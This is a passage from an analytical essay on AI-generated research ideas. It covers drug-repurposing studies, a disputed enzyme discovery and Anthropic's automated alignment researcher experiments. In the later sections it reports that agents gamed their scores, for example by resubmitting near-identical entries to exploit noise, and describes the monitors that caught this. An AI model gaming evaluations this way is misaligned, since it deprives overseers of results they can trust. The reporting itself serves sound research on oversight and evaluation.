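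The experiments had no comparison group of drugs that the same oncologists had chosen without the system, or of drugs drawn at random from the list. Success rates of three in five and one in three sound good for untested ideas, but it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the system, how much from the oncologists' selection, and how much from using a test that many drugs might pass.

Choosing drug combinations is better suited to a machine, because a list of 2,300 drugs allows about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion triples, far more than any laboratory could screen. The researchers tested seven of the system's combinations in two cell lines for synergy, which means that drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. They found mostly synergy in one line, but in the other some of the drugs worked against each other.

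### Liver targets

The liver study included a small comparison with a human scientist. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes contribute to liver scarring. Epigenomic changes are chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in these changes. One of the researchers, Gary Peltz, chose two other targets from the literature.

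The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the system's targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against its third target failed and was toxic. The drugs against Peltz's two targets did not work either, although drugs against one of those targets had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models.

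This is a decent result for the AI, but the sample is very small. If exactly two of five targets work, three chosen at random will include both 30% of the time. The researchers had also narrowed the search to epigenomic targets before the system began.

The Digital Speaker's *AI ‘Superpowers’ or Just a Super Search Engine?* objects that scientists had already studied all the liver treatments the system identified. This weakens the case for calling them discoveries more than the case for their usefulness, because repurposing starts from known drugs. Vorinostat, one of the successful treatments, is already approved for cancer, so doctors know a good deal about its safety.

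### The answer that Imperial College already had

José Penadés's team at Imperial College London studies how bacteria acquire genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance. Some of these genes travel on mobile pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which are found in many bacterial species. The team wanted to know how one cf-PICI could enter so many species, and had found that cf-PICIs use tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can attach to, so a cf-PICI that can use many kinds of tail can reach many species.

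This result was still unpublished when Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top-ranked one was the same as his team's. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

The main objection is that much of the answer was already in print. In 2019, *Hijacking the Hijackers* described related elements that travel in particles made of phage proteins and often cross from one genus of bacteria to another. In 2023, Penadés's team published a paper on how this family of elements takes phage tails, and Fanatical Futurist (2025) points out that the system had that paper as input. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later learned that the elements can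 also pick up tails floating outside cells.

So the missing step was to drop one mistaken assumption. The answer doesn't show whether the system had a reason to reject the assumption or simply overlooked it.

Gottweis and colleagues maintain that the system reached the hypothesis independently, from minimal background information. They also say that what it achieved was to synthesise complex scientific information, which concedes part of the objection. A better reply is that the team that published the 2023 paper had the same information and did not see the answer straight away. A reader who knows the literature but doesn't share a team's assumptions can be very useful to that team, even without adding new facts.

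Still, this is a single case with a known answer, so it doesn't show how often the system's top-ranked explanation is right when nobody knows the answer. Google DeepMind writes that having the insight earlier would have saved the team years, which is plausible if they spent those years on wrong explanations. But they would still have needed experiments to find out that the first of the five explanations was correct. Penadés also supplied the question, which he knew from long experience was worth asking.

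### Who found Anthropic's enzyme system?

Everyone agrees on what the system had to work with at Imperial, but the same question is in dispute for a discovery Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026.

Anthropic's biologists told its Claude models to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude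 model*, the company said that its researchers had only given the initial instructions and done the laboratory experiments.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian report on the dispute, adds that Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

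Anthropic denied this in a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The company said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team couldn't read them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system. Mestre presents his concern as a possibility, and no public evidence shows that his drafts influenced the result.

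Claude may have been able to find the pattern without Mestre's uploads. Mestre says his group analysed data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its agents found on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. If several groups were close to the finding, a search of public data could well have reached it too. Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded anything would be more informative than either side's statements.

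According to Anthropic, people chose the topic and the agents supplied the observation. Mestre suspects that the observation was his and that Claude repeated it to someone else. Which version is right affects both who deserves credit and how good we should think AI is at having ideas, because a model that repeats a user's unpublished finding can appear to have made a discovery.

It matters less for how fast the science moves. Nobody has yet established what ART does, and outside biologists described the results as preliminary. Mestre says his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement and still had not published, so for his group, at least, noticing the pattern was not the bottleneck.

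### The materials study that MIT disavowed

None of these cases shows whether a whole organisation discovers more when AI supplies the candidates. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", which for a few months appeared to have measured this at a US company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with an AI tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations.

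The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the paper, as Futurism reports, and many people cited it as proof that AI-generated ideas lead to more discoveries.

In May 2025 MIT disavowed the paper and asked for its withdrawal. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. MIT did not publish the results of its review, citing student privacy laws, so it remains unclear exactly what was wrong. People still cite the 44% figure in arguments about AI and science, but it should not count as evidence. The paper's failure also doesn't show that AI is no help to materials scientists.

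### What limits biology when hypotheses are plentiful

Google's staff don't think more hypotheses are enough. *Conjecture machines* describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. Annalisa Pawlosky, a scientist on the Co-Scientist team, told the trade magazine R&D World that the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. The two descriptions are closely related, since choosing matters most when experiments are expensive.

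Co-Scientist's ranking is supposed to help with that choice, but the system uses open-access papers, so it can miss work behind paywalls. It also has access to few negative results, because scientists often don't publish them, so an idea that other laboratories have already tried and abandoned may look new and promising.

Guan and colleagues describe a different limit in liver disease, where they write that the main barrier to finding treatments has been the poor quality of the available laboratory and animal models, and that many drugs that looked promising in early studies failed in clinical trials. A laboratory test that uses such a model is called an assay, and some invented numbers can illustrate why its quality matters.

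Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs would help patients, and that an assay passes 90% of these good drugs and 20% of the bad ones. Then 9 good drugs and 198 bad ones pass, so only about 4% of the drugs that pass would help. Doubling the number of candidates yields 18 good drugs and 396 bad ones, which doubles the cost of the trials needed to tell them apart. If a better assay instead passes only 5% of the bad drugs, the original 1,000 candidates yield 9 good drugs and about 50 bad ones, so about 15% of those that pass would help. When trials are scarce, the better assay is therefore far more useful than extra ideas for drugs.

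Designing a better assay also takes ideas, and AI might help with those too. Guan and colleagues developed their organoids because earlier models lacked important cell types and didn't form the thick collagen fibres that scar a human liver. Co-Scientist suggested targets to test in the organoids and ways to study how the drugs worked, but the researchers had built the organoids themselves.

Clinical trials are slow even when the assay is good. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may not reach the tumour at a safe dose, and the body may respond in ways that a few cell lines can't reproduce. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed a drug that nobody had suggested before for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to a Nature Asia press release (2026), Robin's developers say the treatment still needs preclinical and clinical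 testing.

Many alignment experiments are much quicker than this, such as the half-hour training runs of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers. But a benchmark that doesn't predict how a model will behave in use has the same weakness as a poor assay. Testing ten times as many ideas on it also lets through about ten times as many fixes that don't work.

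## Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) is a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an alignment problem. An agent could train a model in under two hours and then get a score for it automatically, and the agents scored far above the researchers' own best attempt. The study matters here mostly because the researchers tried several ways of giving the agents ideas or leaving them to find their own, and the results differed a great deal.

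### The task and its score

As AI systems become more capable, the people supervising them will make more mistakes in judging their work. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a stronger model learns from the weak model's flawed labels. OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced the setup in 2023.

In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and picks the one people preferred. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, was about eight times as large.

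1. The researchers train the teacher on examples with correct labels.
2. The teacher labels a second set of examples and gets many of them wrong.
3. The student learns from the teacher's labels and never sees the correct ones.
4. The researchers train another copy of the student on the correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the distance between the teacher and the ceiling that the student covers:

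PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has covered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. These percentages are invented, but the researchers did score 0.23 and the agents 0.97. A student that does worse than its teacher gets a negative score.

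Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, explain how a student can outperform the teacher whose labels it learns from. They point to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, and call the share of such examples the overlap density. Suppose that in many pairs of answers, the better one is both better formatted and more accurate. A weak teacher that relies only on formatting will label those pairs correctly, and a stronger student can learn from the labels that accuracy matters too. The student can then judge pairs where formatting doesn't help.

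Weak-to-strong supervision is meant for tasks that no human can judge. Those tasks won't have the correct labels needed to calculate the ceiling, so researchers have to develop methods on tasks with known answers and hope the methods carry over. How well the agents' methods transfer therefore matters more than the headline score.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, with ready-made code for training models and for the earlier methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. They had no access to the correct labels, so they sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Nobody gave them a workflow. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

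The human figure comes from two of the authors, who spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23.

The agents were free to invent new methods and had many more hours than the two researchers, who were trying to get the most out of existing methods. A forum post from the same month, *takes on automating alignment*, argues that humans who ran as many experiments could have beaten the agents. The post offers no evidence for this, but one of the agents' simplest methods makes it plausible. It trains the student for two passes on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then for three gentler passes on all of them. Training on the confident labels and training on all the labels were two of the four methods that the researchers had tuned, so somebody looking for new methods could well have tried combining them in the first week. The combination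 scored 0.68, about three times the best human result.

The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. An agent's best score from many attempts is partly due to luck. The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the authors had expected, and the authors disqualified the entries they caught.

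The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 therefore reflects how much searching each side did at least as much as who had the better ideas.

### How one of the methods works

One of the agents' methods, EM posterior, scored 0.78. It uses the student's own opinions from before training to correct the teacher's labels.

1. Ask the untrained student which answer in each pair is better, with several differently worded prompts and with the answers in both orders. Record how strongly it leans each time.
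2. Estimate how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example. The estimate depends on how confident the teacher is, how steady the student's opinion is across prompts, and whether the two agree. There are no correct labels to check against, so the method picks the error rates that best account for the labels the teacher gave.
3. Combine the student's opinion and the teacher's label, using Bayes' rule, into a probability that each answer is the better one.
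4. Train the student on those probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
5. Use the trained student's opinions, which should now be better, to re-estimate the teacher's errors and update the probabilities. Then go through the training and updating once more.

EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting a model to them.

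To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose the untrained student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher, which is right 60% of the time on pairs like this one, picks B. The odds on A are then (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6), about 1.56 to 1, or a probability of 61%. The method overrules the teacher, though without much confidence. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 21%, and the student would learn mostly from the teacher's choice.

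Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive but call a few "alien". Their example is a method named Overlap Density, which scored 0.75. This is a strange example, because Shin and colleagues had already introduced overlap density, under that name and for the same problem, in December 2024. The two procedures do differ. Shin and colleagues start with the examples the teacher is unsure about, then search the rest for examples that resemble them. The agents' method keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups similar texts.

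Another of the agents' methods, Epiplexity, shares its name with a measure in the theoretical paper *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026). The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The agents used a rough practical version, which measures how much the student's error on an example falls during training. If the agents took these concepts from the literature, as seems likely from the names, adapting them was useful work. But it looks more like connecting existing lines of research, the habit that Chen, Zhao and Cohan measured, than like alien science.

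### Vague directions from humans

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different research direction. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 454*, quotes their description of these directions as "very ambiguous and short". His example is combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model already knows without using labels. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, adds that one agent was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to give some training examples more weight than others. None of these directions is specific enough to test, so the agents still had to come up with the research ideas.

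A second team of nine agents worked without directions. They soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, their best score was almost three times the human baseline, which puts it a little below 0.69.

To track how varied the agents' ideas were, Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families of method, and the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy across the agents, in bits, as the work went on. Nine agents working in nine different families would score log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, while six on self-training and three on data filtering would score 0.92. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions but not in the team that had them.

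The team with directions clearly did better, but it's hard to say how much the directions contributed. Agents in a team share their findings, so one lucky discovery can lift a whole team, and this is a comparison of two teams rather than of eighteen independent agents. The directions also both spread the agents across different approaches and pointed them towards ones that alignment researchers thought worth exploring. A third team, with nine directions written by Claude, would help to show which of these effects mattered. Diversity alone may not explain the result, since Chen and colleagues found in their August 2026 follow-up that the breadth of agents' ideas did not track their performance.

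Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, calls proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", but people also chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which covers the company's research as a whole, is more careful. It reports that Claude could already match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

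However, human taste was not especially reliable in the study. The agents succeeded in many directions that the authors had expected to fail, and a researcher who trusted those expectations would have skipped them. Anthropic suggests, as Leike had, that volume might make up for a lack of taste. Wen and colleagues go a little further and ask whether this kind of research needs taste or just diversity, at least if only results matter. Their argument depends on failures being cheap. At $22 per agent-hour, an idea that wastes five hours costs about $110, but if each test needed a large training run, somebody would have to choose which ideas to test.

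### Ideas written in advance

During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before the experiments started. Agents given these ideas made much less progress than agents given vague directions.

One cause was repetition, with the pool heavily skewed towards a few approaches, again including self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the repetition but didn't eliminate it. Claude's ideas in the first Stanford study were also repetitive.

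The other cause was that many ideas sounded principled but didn't work. An agent committed to such an idea kept using compute on it when it could have changed its approach after the first bad results. AI ideas also did worse than hoped in the Stanford study, but participants there had to keep to the proposed method. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when they were free to change methods.

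This is probably the study's most useful finding about ideation. Claude models wrote the ideas for the same problem in both cases, and the main difference was whether they wrote them before or during the experiments. An agent that proposes ideas during the experiments can use the results of methods that have already failed, which were not available when the pool was written. In the formula for research output, the advance pool increased the number of proposals but not the number of tests, and it seems to have lowered the share that worked. A laboratory that asks a model for a thousand ideas and then hands them to its staff may be using the model less effectively than one that has it propose ideas as it runs experiments.

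The evidence is fairly thin because it comes from development runs, and Wen and colleagues say they did not validate the pattern at full scale. Still, two other observations from the same runs fit the pattern well. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and training. Without the sequence, they often ran a quick test of an idea's main assumption and trained a model only if the assumption held.

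Wen and colleagues also prefer agents that read their own training logs over evolutionary search, which keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores. If a bad setting makes training unstable, a good idea gets a terrible score, and evolutionary search may abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the logs can fix the setting and try again. An agent that seems to have better ideas may therefore largely be better at diagnosing problems like this.

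### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods that the agents developed on chat answers and applied them to two new tasks, judging solutions to math problems and judging code. They allowed themselves to tune the settings but not to change the methods.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PGR 0.94 | PGR 0.75 |
| Code | PGR 0.47 | Worse than the teacher's level |

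The 0.47 on code was still double the human baseline. The second method failed there because it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code than on mathematics.

The researchers then tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of human preferences about helpfulness. Their best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

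This can happen because the method corrects the teacher only when the student has a clear opinion, and on this dataset Sonnet's untrained preferences were too weak. If the student gives A a 52% chance, and a teacher who is right 60% of the time picks B, the probability of A falls to 42%. B is still more likely, so the method changes little. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for the model's opinion badly, since they made it answer with a single letter and without reasoning. They may be right, but they had not tried letting it reason first.

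According to the paper, the method in the Sonnet test was EM posterior, which Anthropic describes as the agents' most effective method and the paper describes as one of the top-performing ideas. EM posterior scored 0.78, well below the record of 0.97, so the production test doesn't show how the record-holding method would do. The test was also a single attempt. Its failure is weak evidence that the agents' ideas don't carry over to large models, and there is no evidence yet that they do.

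The difficulty extends beyond methods that agents invent. In another 2026 study, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers compared techniques for training models on tasks beyond human ability, and none performed reliably on three challenges likely to arise in practice.

Cheap experiments on small models let agents try many ideas, but they may also rule out some that would be useful on the systems people care about. In the study, directions that involved reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, mostly failed, as did those that relied on the student model learning from examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues think both might work on more capable models.

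### More directions than researchers?

Wen and colleagues open by claiming that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". Leike, a co-author, made almost the same claim in 2022. Neither version includes a count of directions, and Wen and colleagues assume the claim rather than test it.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes a list of open alignment questions, including some on which it knows of no earlier work. It also asks for weak-to-strong methods that work on long or hard-to-supervise tasks. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* mentions an informal poll at Anthropic in late 2025, in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The tools must therefore be doing a lot of work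 that people would otherwise have to do, which fits a shortage of labour but doesn't rule out a shortage of good ideas as well.

Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main difficulty is instead turning vague concerns into precise questions that somebody can work on, and deciding which of them matter. Three of the five research agendas he considers explicitly say that the right precise questions have not been found.

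These claims are more compatible than they look, because a direction specifies much less than a research idea does. "Combine weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" takes a few seconds to write down, and it was useful to an agent only because the question was already precise and there was already a way to score results. On such problems, there are probably more directions than researchers have the labour to explore. The authors could supply nine for a single problem but had not explored them all themselves. A field can have hundreds of such directions and still have too few well-posed questions.

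### Is the design of evaluations the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues also claim that the key bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, the tests that agents try to do well on. In its summary, Anthropic says only that this could happen.

The claim looks right for this problem. A PGR of 0.97 leaves almost no room for improvement on the chat task, so more ideas for raising it would add very little. A test that predicted what would work on Sonnet would be much more useful.

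This claim is much harder to support for alignment research in general, because the authors chose the problem for its clear score. On the day Anthropic announced the study, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

In *Alignment is not solved*, he had listed areas where researchers can already measure progress. For models in commercial use, for example, one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. He thought that carefully written and revised marking criteria might make progress measurable in other areas. But he also said his team had made little progress in 2025 on training models for hard tasks without clear answers, and that they didn't really know why. The lack of a good test may therefore not be the only obstacle on those tasks.

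Designing an evaluation takes ideas, as designing an assay does, and it is much of what Africa means by making a question precise. If the authors are right, the shortage is moving from ideas about methods to ideas about what to measure. People designed the evaluation in this study, though some agents now design benchmarks.

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for the agents because it hopes that progress on this problem will eventually help with the harder cases. If a method worked across many domains, researchers could use it to train agents to judge work that has no automatic score, such as a plan for a research project. But the method would have to transfer broadly, and the Sonnet test did not find such transfer.

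Where there is no score, people will have to judge the research in other ways. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI system involved, and expects most real evaluation to mix the two. Wen and colleagues can still evaluate the agents' research by reading it, and understanding and verifying a method takes them far less time than coming up with it would have. They expect this to get harder if agents optimise only for results, since a method can score well without people being able to follow it, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible.

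## AI ideas against 28 safety researchers on ten alignment failures

The agents in the weak-to-strong study competed against two of the study's authors. Wen and Kirchner, who worked on that study, then joined Chen Yueh-Han of the Anthropic Fellows Program for a follow-up with a larger human comparison. They collected ideas from 28 safety researchers for fixing common alignment failures, and set automated alignment researchers (AARs) to work on the same failures. They also tested whether the AARs did better when they started from a human researcher's idea.

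Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) first published the study in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They have since dropped "reliably" from the title and narrowed it to "well-characterized" failures. The new title is fairer because every failure they chose already had public benchmarks.

### From a proposal to a score

Work on each failure began with a literature survey. Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents read published papers and wrote up each method as a recipe, with the settings needed to reproduce it. Five AARs, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each AAR repeated the same loop:

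1. Read the survey and the results so far, then rank a few candidate methods.
2. Write a short paper on the best candidate, with its reasoning, training objective and data. The system fixed this text before training, so the AAR could not change its explanation to suit the result.
3. Submit the code to two monitors, which were also language models. One rejected any method that used benchmark data or learned from the answers of a larger model. The other checked that the code did what the paper described.
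4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned scores but never showed the test questions.
6. Post the result and the code to a forum that the other AARs could read.

The target models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Without the ban on learning from larger models, an AAR could have trained a small model to imitate Claude, which would have revealed little about the AAR's ideas.

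The score for each benchmark was the headroom closed, the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method covers:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half its headroom. This measure works like PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score instead of the score reached by training on correct labels.

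Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the AARs tried to raise the geometric mean of the headroom closed on them. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.47, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 0.34. Raising the weakest result from 0.1 to 0.2 would lift the geometric mean to 0.43, while raising the strongest from 0.8 to 0.9 would lift it only to 0.36. If any benchmark doesn't improve, the score is zero.

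This strictness mattered. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom. The same method closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also produced almost no average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. The AARs needed people to choose a good set of tests before their ideas were of much use.

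Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly in response to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that reviewers will miss errors in automated research that is hard to check. Benchmarks reduce that risk only if they measure the right thing, so Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark.

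### The ten failures

The AARs improved the target model's score on all ten failures. The table also shows how many ideas human researchers proposed for each failure and how long the AARs took to beat the best human idea.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed by the best AAR method | Human ideas | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
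| Deception | States something it knows is false when pressured | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | None | – |
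| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | None | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | None | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's opinion | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

Each failure had its own benchmarks, and the target models differed too, so the percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general.

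### One human attempt against 150

The 28 researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. They could use AI to find papers and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times, using different random seeds.

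The best human idea for deception is very similar to the best AAR method. The target model, Gemma 2 2B, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may give a different answer if the user offers a tip for the one they want to hear. The researcher proposed training the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as the targets and concentrating on prompts where pressure had changed its answer.

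The AAR used the same basic mechanism. It added pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue the true passage and correct the false one, which should stop it from learning to contradict everything. The researcher had also included controls for this, but they were less closely matched.

The AAR method closed 82% of the headroom, and the best human idea closed 68%. The extra 14 points seem to come more from refinement than from a better central idea. The researcher who proposed the human idea had described its training settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to see a result and revise the proposal.

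Anthropic's summary of the study gives a much larger gap for deception, 85% against 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several AAR runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas, including the failures. The comparison makes the AARs' ideas look better than they are because it uses only the best of their many attempts.

On the other failures, the AARs beat even the best human ideas by a wider margin. The best human idea closed 12% of the headroom on sycophancy and 10% on jailbreaks. The only idea for power seeking closed 23%, but the trained model failed a check on its general abilities, so the idea officially scored zero. None of the nine ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored above zero.

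But a useful idea can still score zero, because one benchmark that fails to improve is enough to produce that score. The AARs also had this difficulty on social bias, where they took 6.7 hours, or roughly two dozen attempts at the run's average pace, to find a valid method that scored above zero. A researcher who gets one attempt at such a problem will probably fail, however good the idea is.

Across the seven failures, the AARs passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 10.9 hours. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours. These figures are elapsed time for a team of five agents, so 6.4 hours is about 32 hours of agents' work.

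The AARs' final score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upward, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In a hypothetical case where 150 methods were equally good and random variation in the scoring had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method would appear about 8 points better than it really was.

Some AARs tried to exploit that variation. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the AAR had re-run the same model hoping for a higher score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its alignment failure, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winning method. Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes the same behaviour in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. One of the Claude agents in its experiments decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries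 in a row.

The AARs would probably stay ahead on most of the seven failures even after a correction for luck, since the gap on jailbreaks, for instance, is 57 points. An AAR also cost only about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour. Five AARs working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors that trained the models, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour proposal.

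These results are good evidence that a cheap search with feedback beats a single untested proposal. They don't show whether AARs have better ideas than safety researchers. Testing that would require scoring the AARs' first attempts against the human ideas, or giving the researchers the same processors and two days to improve their methods. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AARs search for promising methods, and people refine what the AARs find. They note that researchers at the leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

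### Starting the agents from a human idea

If AARs are short of good ideas, giving them one should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with 60 new runs on the seven failures. In 30 runs, the AARs received one of the human proposals in full and started from it. In the other 30, on the same failures and target models, they chose their own direction.

The AARs given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before changing it. They could then adjust it, combine it with other techniques, or, after a fair trial, abandon it if something else clearly worked better.

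It made no detectable difference. The two sets of runs reached similar scores over about 150 methods. Each failure had only one to seven runs of each kind, so the test could have missed a small benefit, but a large one should have shown up in the combined results.

In a related experiment on variety, Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. One kind had no human idea, one had a single idea shared by all five AARs, and one had a different idea for each AAR. The teams with five different ideas explored more widely at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits across eight families of method (the maximum was 3), compared with 1.5 for teams that shared an idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs all the teams were near 0.4 bits, mostly trying variations on one approach. The teams without a human idea finished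 slightly ahead, but the difference was within the noise.

This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, in which vague human directions helped a lot. That result came from only one team of each kind, so it may have been partly luck. The new AARs also ran on a newer model and began with a survey of published methods, which may have already supplied the useful directions.

The seeded runs tested whether one more human idea, on top of dozens of published ones, improved the result. They can't show that AARs don't need human ideas, because in both kinds of run the AARs read the same human-written literature and worked on failures and benchmarks that people had chosen. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they did not test whether human ideas help.

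The human ideas may also have been too weak to help. Except for the deception ideas, none that passed the ability check closed more than 15% of the headroom by itself. An AAR that starts with such an idea still has to find a better one, as it would if it had started with none. The experiment does show that the AARs could recover from a poor start. Earlier agents found this harder when they committed to specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

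A stronger test would be to give new AARs the winning method from a finished run. If they reached the same score much sooner, or reached a higher one, that would show that a good idea can still save a lot of searching. Another test would be to remove the literature survey and see whether a human idea helps without it.

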